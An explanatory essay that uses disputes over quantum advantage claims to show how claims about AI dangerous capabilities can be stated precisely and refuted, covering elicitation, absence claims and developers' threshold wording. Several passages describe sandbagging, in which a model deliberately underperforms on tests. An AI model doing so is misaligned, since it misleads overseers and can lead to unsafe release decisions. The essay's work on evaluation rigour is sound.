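# Checking AI capability claims: lessons from disputes over quantum advantage

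## What quantum advantage claims and AI capability claims have in common

A quantum computer calculates with physical systems that follow quantum mechanics, such as trapped ions or superconducting circuits. Quantum advantage means that such a machine performs a defined task faster than any classical, or ordinary, computer can at the time. The physicist John Preskill proposed the older name, "quantum supremacy", in 2012. Google made the first such claim for a programmable machine in 2019, and several teams have followed. Rivals and outsiders then wrote better programs for ordinary computers, and some of the claims no longer held.

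AI developers now make announcements that resemble claims of quantum advantage. For example, a company may report that its new model can break into computer networks unaided, or that it cannot give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. In both fields, the developer owns the system, usually chooses the tests and runs them first, and outsiders have trouble repeating the work.

Claims in both fields can affect investment and policy before anyone has checked them. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at IBM and Pasqal, which both build quantum computers, calls quantum advantage a guide for allocating research investment. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a July 2026 blog post about today's noisy, medium-sized quantum computers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told a commenter that quantum startups, including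 some he considers intellectually dishonest, were going public one after another in multi-billion-dollar offerings. A finding about an AI model can delay the model's release or give a government grounds for restricting it.

### Qubits, circuits and classical simulation

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, its quantum counterpart, consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to the squared sizes of the amplitudes. Qubits can become entangled, which means that listing a separate state for each qubit can't describe the group. A full description of *n* qubits therefore takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> amplitudes, one for every string of *n* zeros and ones.

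A quantum circuit is a program for a quantum computer. It consists of a sequence of gates, each of which changes the state of one or two qubits, followed by a measurement that yields one string. Amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so different routes to the same string can cancel. Calculating what remains is the laborious part for an ordinary computer.

Classical simulation means reproducing a quantum computer's output on an ordinary machine. The most direct way is to store every amplitude. At eight bytes each, 30 qubits need about 9 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop. The 53 qubits of Google's 2019 processor need about 72 million gigabytes, and every further qubit doubles the memory needed. Programmers can avoid storing every amplitude by exploiting the circuit's layout, its depth or the pattern of its entanglement. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum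 advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) produced samples for one 70-qubit circuit while holding only 2<sup>35</sup> amplitudes at a time, about 275 gigabytes, where the direct method would have needed 2<sup>70</sup>. Any estimate of how long a simulation would take therefore applies to a particular method.

Real gates also sometimes fail, and physicists call the resulting errors noise. According to the physicist Dominik Hangleiter's *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), two-qubit gates in Google's 2019 experiment failed about 0.6% of the time and measurements about 4%. A circuit of 500 gates that each fail 0.6% of the time runs without a fault about one time in twenty. Fidelity measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the state the machine prepared matches the intended one. Large experiments of this type mostly reported fidelities around 0.001. On a simple picture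 of the noise, that means roughly one output string in a thousand carries the signal and the rest are close to random.

The task in most of these experiments is random circuit sampling. The experimenters draw a circuit at random, run it, record the output string, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. A perfect machine would produce some strings more often than others, with probabilities set by the circuit, and the task is to match those probabilities. The strings have no practical use. Hangleiter concedes that the choice can look unfair, since physicists designed the task to suit the quantum device and to be as hard as possible for its classical competitor. A random circuit has no regular structure that a programmer could use as a shortcut.

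This makes results hard to check, a problem in every dispute in the field. To score the strings, an experimenter needs the ideal probability of each one, and computing those probabilities is the task that ordinary computers are supposed to be unable to do. As Qiu and colleagues put it, if no classical computer can simulate a circuit, no classical computer can check its output. Bill Fefferman, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, describes the practical response in his lecture slides as a search for a "Goldilocks" size. The circuit must be large enough to be hard to simulate, but small enough that noise does not drown out the signal and somebody can still verify the result. The range of suitable sizes changes whenever classical methods improve.

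### Three requirements for an advantage

Hangleiter lists roughly the same requirements for quantum advantage as most of the field. The experimenters must specify a computational task in advance. The gap between quantum and classical running times must grow as the problem grows, and the task must be beyond any classical machine available at the time.

Specifying the task keeps a physical system from counting as an example of quantum advantage merely because it is hard to simulate. Nobody can simulate a splashing bucket of water molecule by molecule, but the bucket has not computed anything. A quantum computer has to accept an input, here the description of a circuit, and someone has to program it to handle that input.

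The growing gap is more about how the effort grows than about any single measured running time. Quanta Magazine (2023) quotes the physicist Aram Harrow on the usual test, which is whether the effort rises exponentially or only polynomially with the problem size *n*. For example, *n*<sup>3</sup> steps is polynomial growth and 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps is exponential growth. At *n* = 20 the counts are 8,000 and about a million. At *n* = 60 they are 216,000 and about a billion billion. A faster chip does little to close a gap that large, although a better algorithm might remove it.

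Every quantum advantage claim compares a quantum computer with what classical computers could do at the time. A team that reproduces a 2019 experiment on a classical computer three years later ends the advantage but doesn't show that it never existed.

Lanes and colleagues define quantum advantage differently. They require that somebody can rigorously validate the output, and that the quantum machine beats classical computing alone on efficiency, cost or accuracy. In 2025 they wrote that several experiments whose teams had claimed an advantage did not meet this standard, because nobody could certify the samples. Their employer was a competitor of those teams. The following July, IBM (2026) announced a result that its press release said "achieves the fundamental criteria for quantum advantage", which it named as performance beyond leading classical methods and trust in the answer. This doesn't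 make the stricter definition wrong, but companies probably do sometimes prefer definitions that suit their machines.

The main disputes, in order:

- 2019: Google, random circuit sampling on 53 qubits
- 2020: the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), a sampling task with particles of light
- 2021: USTC, random circuit sampling on 56 qubits
- 2023: IBM, a simulation of interacting magnetic spins on 127 qubits
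- 2025: D-Wave, a physics simulation on a quantum annealer, a more specialised type of machine
- 2026: IBM with the University of Chicago and other partners, three separate results

IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents the three results of 2026 together. *QSim-Arena* (2026) lists two earlier experiments, IBM's 127-qubit experiment and the annealing experiment, among the claims that better classical methods have narrowed. *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, 2026) reports classical calculations that were more accurate than an annealer on some problems.

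Specialists disagree about whether anyone has achieved a quantum advantage. When Hangleiter informally polled people who work on quantum computing, fewer than half believed that anyone had. He thinks someone has. Many of those polled had heard that Google's 2019 experiment had been simulated but had not followed the larger experiments. As far as he knows, nobody has simulated those, though USTC's 2021 experiment looks possible to simulate. The philosopher Amit Hagar argued in a 2026 preprint that, with one clear exception, every flagship demonstration had lost its standing within eighteen months. Aaronson replied that the sampling experiments had quite clearly passed what existing classical computers can easily simulate. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a defeat. Hagar includes theorems about how noisy circuits behave as they grow, and he accepts that nobody has reproduced the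 samples from the larger random-circuit experiments end to end. Specialists disagree even though they have public data and a precisely defined task, and AI evaluators usually have neither.

### What a dangerous-capability claim is

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to give serious help with causing harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Developers make most claims about these capabilities, in the reports (often called system cards) they publish alongside new models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, sometimes before release, as do a few independent research groups.

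The evidence varies a good deal in strength. A tester may give the model a virology exam, or have it attack a copy of a company's network to see how far it gets. A more expensive design asks novices to attempt a task, some with the model and some without, to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the best alternative they already have. A model can pass the exam but provide little uplift, because much of what it knows is in textbooks or because the hard part is the laboratory work.

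The results of AI capability tests depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails a hacking exercise with one attempt and no tools may succeed with fifty attempts and a terminal. A model may also score below its real ability because of sandbagging, in which the model or its developer deliberately lowers its performance on a test.

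The two fields are most alike in elicitation. "No ordinary computer can do this" and "this model cannot do that" both rest on the assumption that nobody will find a better method. Quantum developers have been proved wrong several times by people who had no access to their hardware but found better classical methods. The value of a report that a model failed, like that of a report that the known simulation programs were too slow, depends on how hard and how skilfully people tried.

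Large developers have published safety policies that require particular precautions for models with particular abilities, so a test result can determine whether a company releases a model, which requests it blocks and how tightly it guards the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Governments can use the same findings to justify restrictions on access or export. A company may also have to act without a clear result. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out.

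### Theory, incentives and publication

Quantum claims rest partly on complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires. Aaronson and Chen (2016) showed that, if a natural assumption about hardness holds, no polynomial-time classical algorithm can pass a statistical test that a quantum sampler's outputs do pass. So a sceptic who expects a fast simulation has to explain why that assumption is wrong, as well as why past attempts failed. Theory can also rule out quantum speedups. In November 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) described a new proof that rules out a class of hoped-for speedups, in which a quantum computer would compute a yes-or-no property of exponentially many random bits far faster than any classical method.

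This support is limited because the strongest theoretical evidence concerns nearly perfect sampling, while most of the experiments ran at fidelities around 0.001. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, a blog version of his argument on Quantum Frontiers, Hangleiter says this gap is probably the strongest objection to his view. He grants that all of complexity theory rests on belief, and he is sure he would bet a pizza that nobody will find an efficient algorithm for the regime of the experiments.

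Beliefs of this sort can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis. At least one argument that ordinary computers cannot efficiently sample from certain noisy quantum circuits had used the stronger version as a premise. Its conclusion may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, consequences of a false hypothesis can be true, but it now needs other support. The practical effect is small so far. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) finds that the proof's guaranteed running time beats trying every possibility only when the input size is a number with over 300 million digits. Results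 about how running time grows with input size do not establish how long an ordinary computer needs to sample from a circuit of 53 or 70 qubits.

AI has no comparable theory of what a model cannot do. The closest thing is empirical scaling laws, which predict how a model's average error at guessing the next piece of text falls as developers add data and computing power. They do not predict whether a given model can write a working exploit. When a tester reports that a model cannot do a task, nearly all the evidence is the model's failed attempts.

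The incentives differ too. A quantum developer gains only from a strong result, so readers know to suspect exaggeration, and rivals have every reason to attack the claim. An AI developer may gain from a strong result, which impresses customers and investors, or from a weak result on a dangerous capability, which can spare the company a delay, expensive safeguards or a regulator's attention. An outsider who sees only the headline cannot tell whether to adjust the result up or down. Sandbagging has no real counterpart in the quantum disputes, because no team has wanted its processor to look worse than it was.

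Quantum teams can usually publish their evidence. IBM and the University of Chicago posted their circuits and output strings when they announced their result on 30 July 2026, so critics could test it without permission or a quantum computer. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan had computed the exact probability of each of the 2,051 strings published from the first version of the experiment, which took 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). The experimenters responded with a revised circuit, and by November Qiu and colleagues had sampled from it on eight processors.

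A developer who finds that a model can help design a pathogen cannot safely publish the transcript, because it may help someone else design one. Even harmless-looking test questions become less useful once they are public, since later models may train on them. Outsiders often get only a summary and a score, and they have to trust the developer that these accurately reflect what the model did.

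## Stating the claim so that it can be refuted

Disputes about quantum advantage often begin with disagreement about what a team claimed. For example, *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) lists IBM's 127-qubit experiment of 2023 as a claim of quantum advantage that classical calculations have refuted. IBM had called the result evidence of "quantum utility", which Lanes and colleagues define as accurate computation at scales beyond exact, brute-force simulation. The classical calculations that matched the experiment were approximate, not brute-force, so they refute a claim of advantage but not a claim of utility.

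### Three versions of the sampling task

Google's 2019 claim is also harder to state than it looks. The processor ran at a fidelity of about 0.002, so nobody thinks that it matched the circuit's ideal probabilities. Hangleiter says that perhaps the trickiest question in judging quantum advantage is what the noisy experiments actually did. He gives three possible answers, each of which requires success on typical random circuits, but not on every one.

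The most natural choice is a distribution task, in which the goal is to produce strings from any distribution within a fixed statistical distance of the ideal one. (Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of strings.) A classical competitor may use any method, and the definition requires no assumptions about the device. However, the number of samples needed to test for success grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Noise is also a problem. Suppose that a machine with fidelity 0.001 returns an ideal sample one time in a thousand and a uniformly random string otherwise. For a typical random circuit, its distance from the ideal distribution is about 0.3675, while the distance for uniformly random guessing is about 0.3679. If the limit is loose enough for the machine to pass, guessing will also pass or barely miss.

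A score task is to reach a stated cross-entropy score (XEB), the number that the experimenters report. For Google's experiment, that would be about 0.002. The score is the average ideal probability of the strings that the machine returned, multiplied by 2<sup>*n*</sup>, minus 1. Ideal sampling scores about 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. The checker can estimate the score from relatively few samples and treat the device as a black box. A classical rival has more freedom in this task because it needs to match only the score, not the right distribution, and some fast programs score well without simulating the circuit. According to Hangleiter, the evidence that this task is hard is subtle and very sensitive to the required score.

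Hangleiter prefers a fidelity task, which concerns the quantum state just before measurement. The device, or its rival, must sample from a state whose fidelity with the ideal state is at least a stated value. It must be able to do this for any measurement in a standard set, and someone else picks the measurement after the state is fixed.

Without that commitment, a rival could take the ideal state and make all 2<sup>*n*</sup> amplitudes the same size, leaving their phases (the counterpart of plus and minus signs) alone. The altered state has a fidelity of about π/4, or 0.79, with the ideal one, yet measuring it in the ordinary way gives uniformly random strings. Someone flipping coins could therefore claim a fidelity hundreds of times higher than Google's.

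The fidelity task forces a classical rival to do a real simulation, but it also requires more trust in the device. The experimenters measured each circuit in only one way, so a reader has to believe they could have measured the same state another way with similar quality. Hangleiter thinks a physicist should accept this. Changing the measurement alters only single-qubit gates, which had low error rates, and the teams' noise tests gave no sign that later gates affected how well the machine had prepared the state. A cryptographer who suspects the seller of faking a quantum computer might not accept it. In one recent experiment, the team chose the measurement only after preparing the state, which removes the need for the assumption.

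Google's 2019 paper described sampling a circuit's output with a cross-entropy score high enough to require a prohibitive amount of classical computation, and did not state the fidelity task. Hangleiter raises this objection himself, in the voice of a "task historian" who complains that the requirement to handle any measurement is an after-the-fact adjustment. He accepts the point, but replies that we should care about what task the experiments can be said to have solved, given everything researchers have learned since. He adds that the teams did far more testing than the score alone required, to show that they had prepared the intended state, and that nobody has ruled out an advantage on the score task either.

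This is a good account of what the machines did, but it is less useful for judging whether Google's team did what it said it would do. The fast programs that threaten the claim about the score task do not threaten the claim about the fidelity task, so the revision sets aside the version most exposed to attack. Hangleiter is open about the change, and readers can judge the two versions separately.

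### What counts as a rebuttal

LaRose takes quantum advantage to mean that a quantum computer performs a well-defined task faster than people believe any classical computer can. The review then grades the replies to such claims:

- A *challenge* is any work that shows a significant improvement in the time needed to simulate the experiment classically.
- A *weak refutation* is evidence, from a better algorithm or a numerical demonstration, that reasonably expected future classical computers could simulate the experiment.
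- A *strong refutation* is a classical simulation of the experiment that runs faster than the quantum computer did.

LaRose lists eleven claims made between October 2019 and March 2024. Two had met a strong refutation, four a weak refutation and two a challenge. The other three stood unrefuted. The grades separate estimates from finished calculations, which is useful because critics often publish the estimate first. The earliest challenge to Google's experiment was an estimate that a supercomputer could do the same task in days, and five years later nobody had run that calculation.

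How far a classical simulation undermines a claim of quantum advantage depends on the definition of advantage. Suppose a classical cluster takes a week to reproduce what a quantum processor did in three minutes. Hangleiter's definition requires that no classical machine of the time can do the task, so the advantage is gone. Under LaRose's definition, the quantum computer is still faster, and the simulation is not a strong refutation.

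Under the definition that Lanes and colleagues proposed, a claim can fail even if no classical method rivals it, because the result must also be rigorously validated. A team can validate its result with error bars, obtained through error correction or formally proven ways of reducing errors, or with a check that an ordinary computer can do efficiently. Lanes and colleagues argue that a fair comparison with classical methods is impossible without validation. The other half of their definition is looser, because a team that loses on speed can claim an advantage in cost or accuracy instead, unless it named its measure beforehand. Unlike Hangleiter, they also do not require the gap between quantum and classical performance to grow with the size of the problem.

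### Presence, superiority and absence

"No classical computer can do this" is a universal negative. It covers every program that anyone could write, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Failed simulations make the claim more believable but can't prove it, and one successful simulation refutes it. Only some claims about AI systems have this form.

A presence claim is a claim that a system can do something, such as break into a particular kind of server. One sound demonstration establishes it, even if other people fail to get the same result, since they may have used the model badly. A critic has to show that the demonstration was unsound, perhaps because a person supplied the key step or the answer was in the training data.

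A superiority claim holds that a system does something no existing alternative can match. Quantum advantage is one example, since it combines a presence claim, that the quantum processor can perform a task, with a universal negative, that nothing else can match it. A single alternative that performs as well is enough to refute it. The nearest AI equivalent is a claim of uplift, which is false if novices do just as well with a textbook and a search engine as they do with the model.

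An absence claim is the claim that a system cannot do something dangerous, and one success by a better tester refutes it. Decisions to release a model often rest on claims of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name the argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities as one of three that safety cases for advanced AI typically use. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses acceptable risk.)

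In full, the quantum claim is that every classical method fails at the task with the resources available at the time. The absence claim is that every way of prompting, equipping and further training the model, within some budget, fails to produce the dangerous result. The two claims have the same logical form, and better elicitation corresponds to better classical simulation.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave up a claim that a capability was absent, without claiming that it was present. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels of concern, High and Critical. The company had assessed earlier models as High for cybersecurity, which implied that they had not reached Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model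 still in development.

The presence claim followed on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

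These demonstrations establish specific abilities, but the threshold is broader. One of the two ways to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A browser and an operating system are two kinds of system, so concluding that the ability extends to many requires an inference. That inference is reasonable when the aim is caution, but a sceptic could accept every demonstration and still dispute the conclusion. Specifying the number and type of systems in the threshold would leave less room for dispute.

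### Where the parallel fails

The parallel works best for tasks with a clear finish, such as producing a working exploit. LaRose's grades apply to these tasks with small changes. Substantially raising a model's score with better prompts counts as a challenge. Evidence that tools expected in the next year would let the model finish the task is a weak refutation. A strong refutation is the model finishing the stated task within the stated budget.

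A single novice's success with a model doesn't refute the claim that the model gives novices "no uplift", because some novices will succeed without any AI. To refute it, a critic has to compare groups of novices with and without the model and find a difference too large to be explained by chance.

A classical simulation produces the output strings that are in dispute, but nobody can safely or lawfully carry a test of biological weapons assistance through to the end. Testers use harmless substitutes instead. Strictly speaking, success on a substitute refutes only a claim about that substitute, so the developer can always reply that the real task is harder.

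The biggest difference is probably in what a late refutation means. When someone finds a faster classical algorithm, defenders of a quantum experiment can still say that it had an advantage at the time. Hangleiter admits that "at the time" is vague, because it depends on how long people get to try, but the defence is fair. It doesn't work for an absence claim. If a tester finds in December that an unusual prompt brings out a dangerous ability in a model released in June, then the model had that ability in June, and anyone who happened on the prompt could have used it. If the developer also published the weights, it cannot take them back. The mistaken claim may already have put people at risk, whereas a quantum team that is wrong loses prestige and perhaps some investors.

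AI capability claims also differ from the quantum disputes because a model may sandbag. If one does, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. The second option assumes something near the worst case instead of measuring the ability directly.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Take the sentence "the model does not meaningfully help novices build weapons". No result could refute it as it stands. Faced with a bad result, a developer could say that the help was not meaningful, that the participants were not really novices, or that the test was not really about weapons. Here is a version that somebody could refute, with an invented model and invented figures:

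> Participants with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory training have eight weeks and $5,000 of supplies to complete a specified virology procedure on a harmless virus. Access to version 2.1 of Model X, as it stood on 1 November 2026 with its safeguards switched off, raises the share who succeed by no more than 10 percentage points. The comparison group has the same time and money and uses only tools available in 2021. Participants with the model may also use web search, coding tools and $2,000 of computing each.

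If a trial under these conditions found a difference clearly above 10 points, it would refute the claim. How many people the trial would need is a statistical question. The 10-point limit, which replaces "meaningfully", is a judgement about acceptable risk, and stating it lets others dispute it.

The claim gives the version and date because developers sometimes update models without changing the name, and because new tools can make an unchanged model more capable. The quantum experiments had a similar difficulty, since the exact two-qubit gates on the superconducting processors depended on the chip, so the teams did not solve quite the same task. Switching the safeguards off separates what the model can do from what the developer currently lets people do with it.

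The comparator is the difficult part because nobody can give participants the internet of 2021. In practice, the testers would ban AI tools and accept that the search results are newer. They should say so, because a critic could reasonably object that some of those results contain AI-written instructions.

A precise claim can be true but of no interest if the developer chooses a very unskilled user and a very small budget. The example above leaves out trained biologists, organised groups and anyone who fine-tunes the model, and the step from a harmless virus to a weapon needs a separate argument. The user and the budget should therefore match the attackers people worry about. Anthropic changed its policy in roughly this direction in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped specifics such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and instead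 required testers to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. That is a better target, though an outsider can check a figure of 1% more easily than a judgement about adversaries.

### The wording of current thresholds

Developers' policies already contain some of these details. For its High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI specifies the user (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), the task (creating a known biological or chemical threat) and the comparator (unlimited access to the tools available in 2021). It does not say how much assistance is "meaningful".

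The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The threshold for known types concerns models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The policy does not define "significantly" or specify what the help is measured against. The threshold for novel weapons is more exact, mostly in its footnotes. It specifies the user (a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes), the harm (on the scale of COVID-19 or worse) and the baseline (a world with only the best AI models of 2023).

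The comparator should have a fixed date. If every company compared its new model with whatever else was available that month, including rivals' models, each could truthfully report almost no uplift while the models together made weapons much easier to build. A baseline of 2021 or 2023 prevents this.

OpenAI and Anthropic both attach numbers to their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress. In its example, effective scale grows ninefold in a baseline year, so it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Arguments over the thresholds have continued despite these numbers. Anthropic revised its threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided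 that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The wording is looser across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. OpenAI does put figures on severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no figure for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, which its safeguards must do. Vague wording may also matter in court, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each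 violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

An AI developer could commit to the user, the task, the budget and the size of effect, and leave its testers free to improve their methods. Until 2024 Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It then switched to requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, arguing that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed often. This is a fair objection to fixing the tests but not to fixing the claim. Quantum researchers fix the claim by specifying the circuit and the score, and anyone may challenge it with any classical algorithm.

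Developers will keep revising their thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI still used the 2025 wording of its Critical cybersecurity threshold, but it had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell this from sensible adaptation.

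## Choosing what to compare against

Google's 2019 claim of quantum advantage compared a measured time with an estimated one. The company's 53-qubit processor, Sycamore, took 200 seconds to run a random circuit of 20 cycles and return a million strings. (A cycle is a layer of single-qubit gates followed by a layer of two-qubit gates.) Google's team estimated that Summit, a leading supercomputer of the day, would need 10,000 years for the same job. Most of the argument since then has been about that estimate.

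### Estimates of days instead of millennia

Summit's working memory could not hold all 2<sup>53</sup> amplitudes, so Google's team assumed a method that needs less memory and more time. It cuts the circuit into two halves and simulates each half in full. Because some gates cross the cut, the program must repeat this for every combination of values those gates can pass between the halves, then add up the results. Google had chosen its gates with such methods in mind. Aaronson explains in *Quantum supremacy* (2019) that the running time of some of these methods grows like 4<sup>*k*</sup> with Google's new two-qubit gates, but only like 2<sup>*k*</sup> with the older type, where *k* is the number of gates. Aaronson, who had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature*, considered the choice entirely within the rules.

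The paper leaked a month early, and IBM replied two days before the official announcement. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, pointed out that Summit had disks as well as working memory, and that the disks could hold the full list of amplitudes nearly four times over. A program could read the amplitudes in slices, apply as many gates as possible to each slice and write it back. They estimated that this would take 2.55 days, about three quarters of it spent reading and writing disks. The simulation would also produce every amplitude at high fidelity, which is much more than Sycamore did.

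The IBM team wrote, "we did not carry out these computations". They took their speeds from published runs on other machines and from internal benchmarks, and their figure was still an estimate when LaRose reviewed the dispute. IBM's *On “quantum supremacy”*, a blog post from the same week, nevertheless concluded that Google had not reached the threshold for quantum supremacy.

Aaronson saw little reason to doubt IBM's analysis but rejected its conclusion. Three minutes against 2.5 days is still a speedup of about 1,200 times. Two more qubits on Google's chip would have overflowed Summit's disks, and 60 qubits would have required 33 Summits. He expected that teams could achieve quantum supremacy, lose it for a while and achieve it again, and he advised experimenters to leave a margin for better classical algorithms.

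Sycamore was probably faster at the task than any classical computer that existed in October 2019. But if IBM's analysis is right, Google's estimate of 10,000 years was more than a million times too high when it was published, because Summit already had the disk storage that IBM's method needed. Google's team had overlooked an available method, which is a worse mistake than failing to foresee a new one.

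LaRose reports that in February 2020 a group using tensor networks estimated the job would take 195 days on Summit. That May, *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020), which describes a simulator tested on Alibaba's cloud, lowered the estimate to under 20 days. The simulator's developers split the job into many nearly identical pieces, timed some on comparable hardware and multiplied to estimate the total. LaRose gives the simulator's time as twelve hours, but that figure assumes the processors run at their full theoretical speed. In tests on shallower circuits, they reached about 15% of that speed.

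### The first completed runs

Pan and Zhang (2021, *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*) finished a calculation on the full 20-cycle circuit in March 2021, using 60 graphics processors (GPUs) for five days. As far as they knew, nobody had previously computed the probability of even one of the circuit's output strings.

But Pan and Zhang did a different task from Google's. They set 32 of the 53 bits to zero and varied the other 21, so the most computationally demanding part of the calculation had to run only once for all 2<sup>21</sup> combinations. This gave them exact probabilities for about two million strings. Together, these strings had a cross-entropy score of about zero. Pan and Zhang then kept the million most likely strings, which raised the score to 0.739, compared with Google's 0.002.

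*Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of tensor-network methods, describes the March method as effectively reducing 10,000 years to five days, with the caveat that the samples are correlated. Sycamore drew its strings independently from all 2<sup>53</sup> possibilities, and someone using the March method would have had to repeat the calculation thousands of times to do the same.

The first completed run of the real task came in November 2021, when Pan, Chen and Zhang produced about a million uncorrelated strings at an estimated fidelity of 0.0037, nearly twice Google's (*Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*). The job took 15 hours on 512 GPUs, so Sycamore was still about 270 times faster. The researchers estimated that an exascale supercomputer (one that performs a billion billion operations a second) would ideally need only "a few dozens of seconds". That assumes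 an efficient implementation, and their own GPUs had run at about 19% of peak speed.

### How noise helped the simulators

A classical simulation only had to match Sycamore's fidelity, which was about 0.002. The simplest way to do this is to mix 2,000 perfect samples with 998,000 random strings. The mixture scores about 0.002 and takes a five-hundredth of the work of producing a million perfect samples, but nobody could compute even 2,000 perfect samples at the time.

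Pan and colleagues found a way to get approximate results with less computation. In a tensor network, each gate becomes a small array of numbers, and a link joins two arrays wherever a qubit passes from one gate to the next. Each link can take the value 0 or 1, and the computer finds an amplitude by adding up the contributions from every combination of link values. The amount of computation depends mostly on how densely the arrays are connected, because dense connections force the computer to build enormous intermediate arrays.

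Breaking a link means keeping the terms in which its value is 0 and discarding those in which it is 1. The result is an equal sum of the correct final state and the state the circuit would produce if an error struck the qubit at that point. In a random circuit, these two states have almost nothing in common, so the fidelity of the sum with the correct state is about one half.

Each further break halves the fidelity, so after *K* breaks it is about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. Pan and colleagues broke eight links, which removed four two-qubit gates whose absence made the rest of the network much easier to combine. Eight breaks give 1/256, or about 0.0039, and a further approximation reduced this to 0.0037. A ninth break would have brought it to about 0.0019, just under Google's figure. If Sycamore had run at a fidelity of 0.5, the team could have broken only one link.

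Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, generated strings faster than the quantum processor. They used 1,432 GPUs to produce three million strings with a score of 0.002 in 86.4 seconds, while Sycamore had needed 600 seconds for three million. LaRose counts this as the first strong refutation of Google's claim.

The result from Zhao and colleagues refutes the claim about the score more clearly than the claim about fidelity. They computed only about 0.03% of the network's pieces, which gave them rough probabilities for some three billion strings, and kept the three million that looked most likely. Selecting likely strings raises the score but not the fidelity, which they measured at about 0.018%, less than a tenth of Google's. The work grows in proportion to the fidelity, so matching Google's fidelity might have taken the same GPUs around 16 minutes, compared with Sycamore's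 ten. This is a rough estimate, and a larger cluster or a better program could close the gap. LaRose notes that the team has since reported a fiftyfold improvement.

The paper also says the simulation refutes Google's claim on energy, but by its own figures the GPUs used 13.7 kilowatt-hours and Sycamore used 4.3. A team that had defined quantum advantage by energy use could still claim it.

### The experiments that nobody has simulated

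Google's researchers recalculated with the better algorithms in *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2023). They estimated that Frontier, Summit's successor, could reproduce the 2019 experiment in six seconds, about 50 billion times less than the original estimate of 10,000 years. Frontier is less than ten times as fast as Summit, so almost all of the change came from better methods.

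| Experiment | Estimate by the team that ran it | Google's estimate in 2023 | Completed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 53 qubits, 2019 | 10,000 years | 6 seconds | Yes |
| USTC, 56 qubits, June 2021 | At least 8 years | 20 minutes | None known |
| USTC, 60 qubits, September 2021 | 48,000 years | 40 days | None known |
| Google, 70 qubits, 2023 | 50 years | The same | None known |
| Google, 67 qubits, 2023 | 10,000 years, or 12 with all disk storage | The same | None known |
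| USTC, 83 qubits, 2024 | 6.4 billion years | Not covered | None known |

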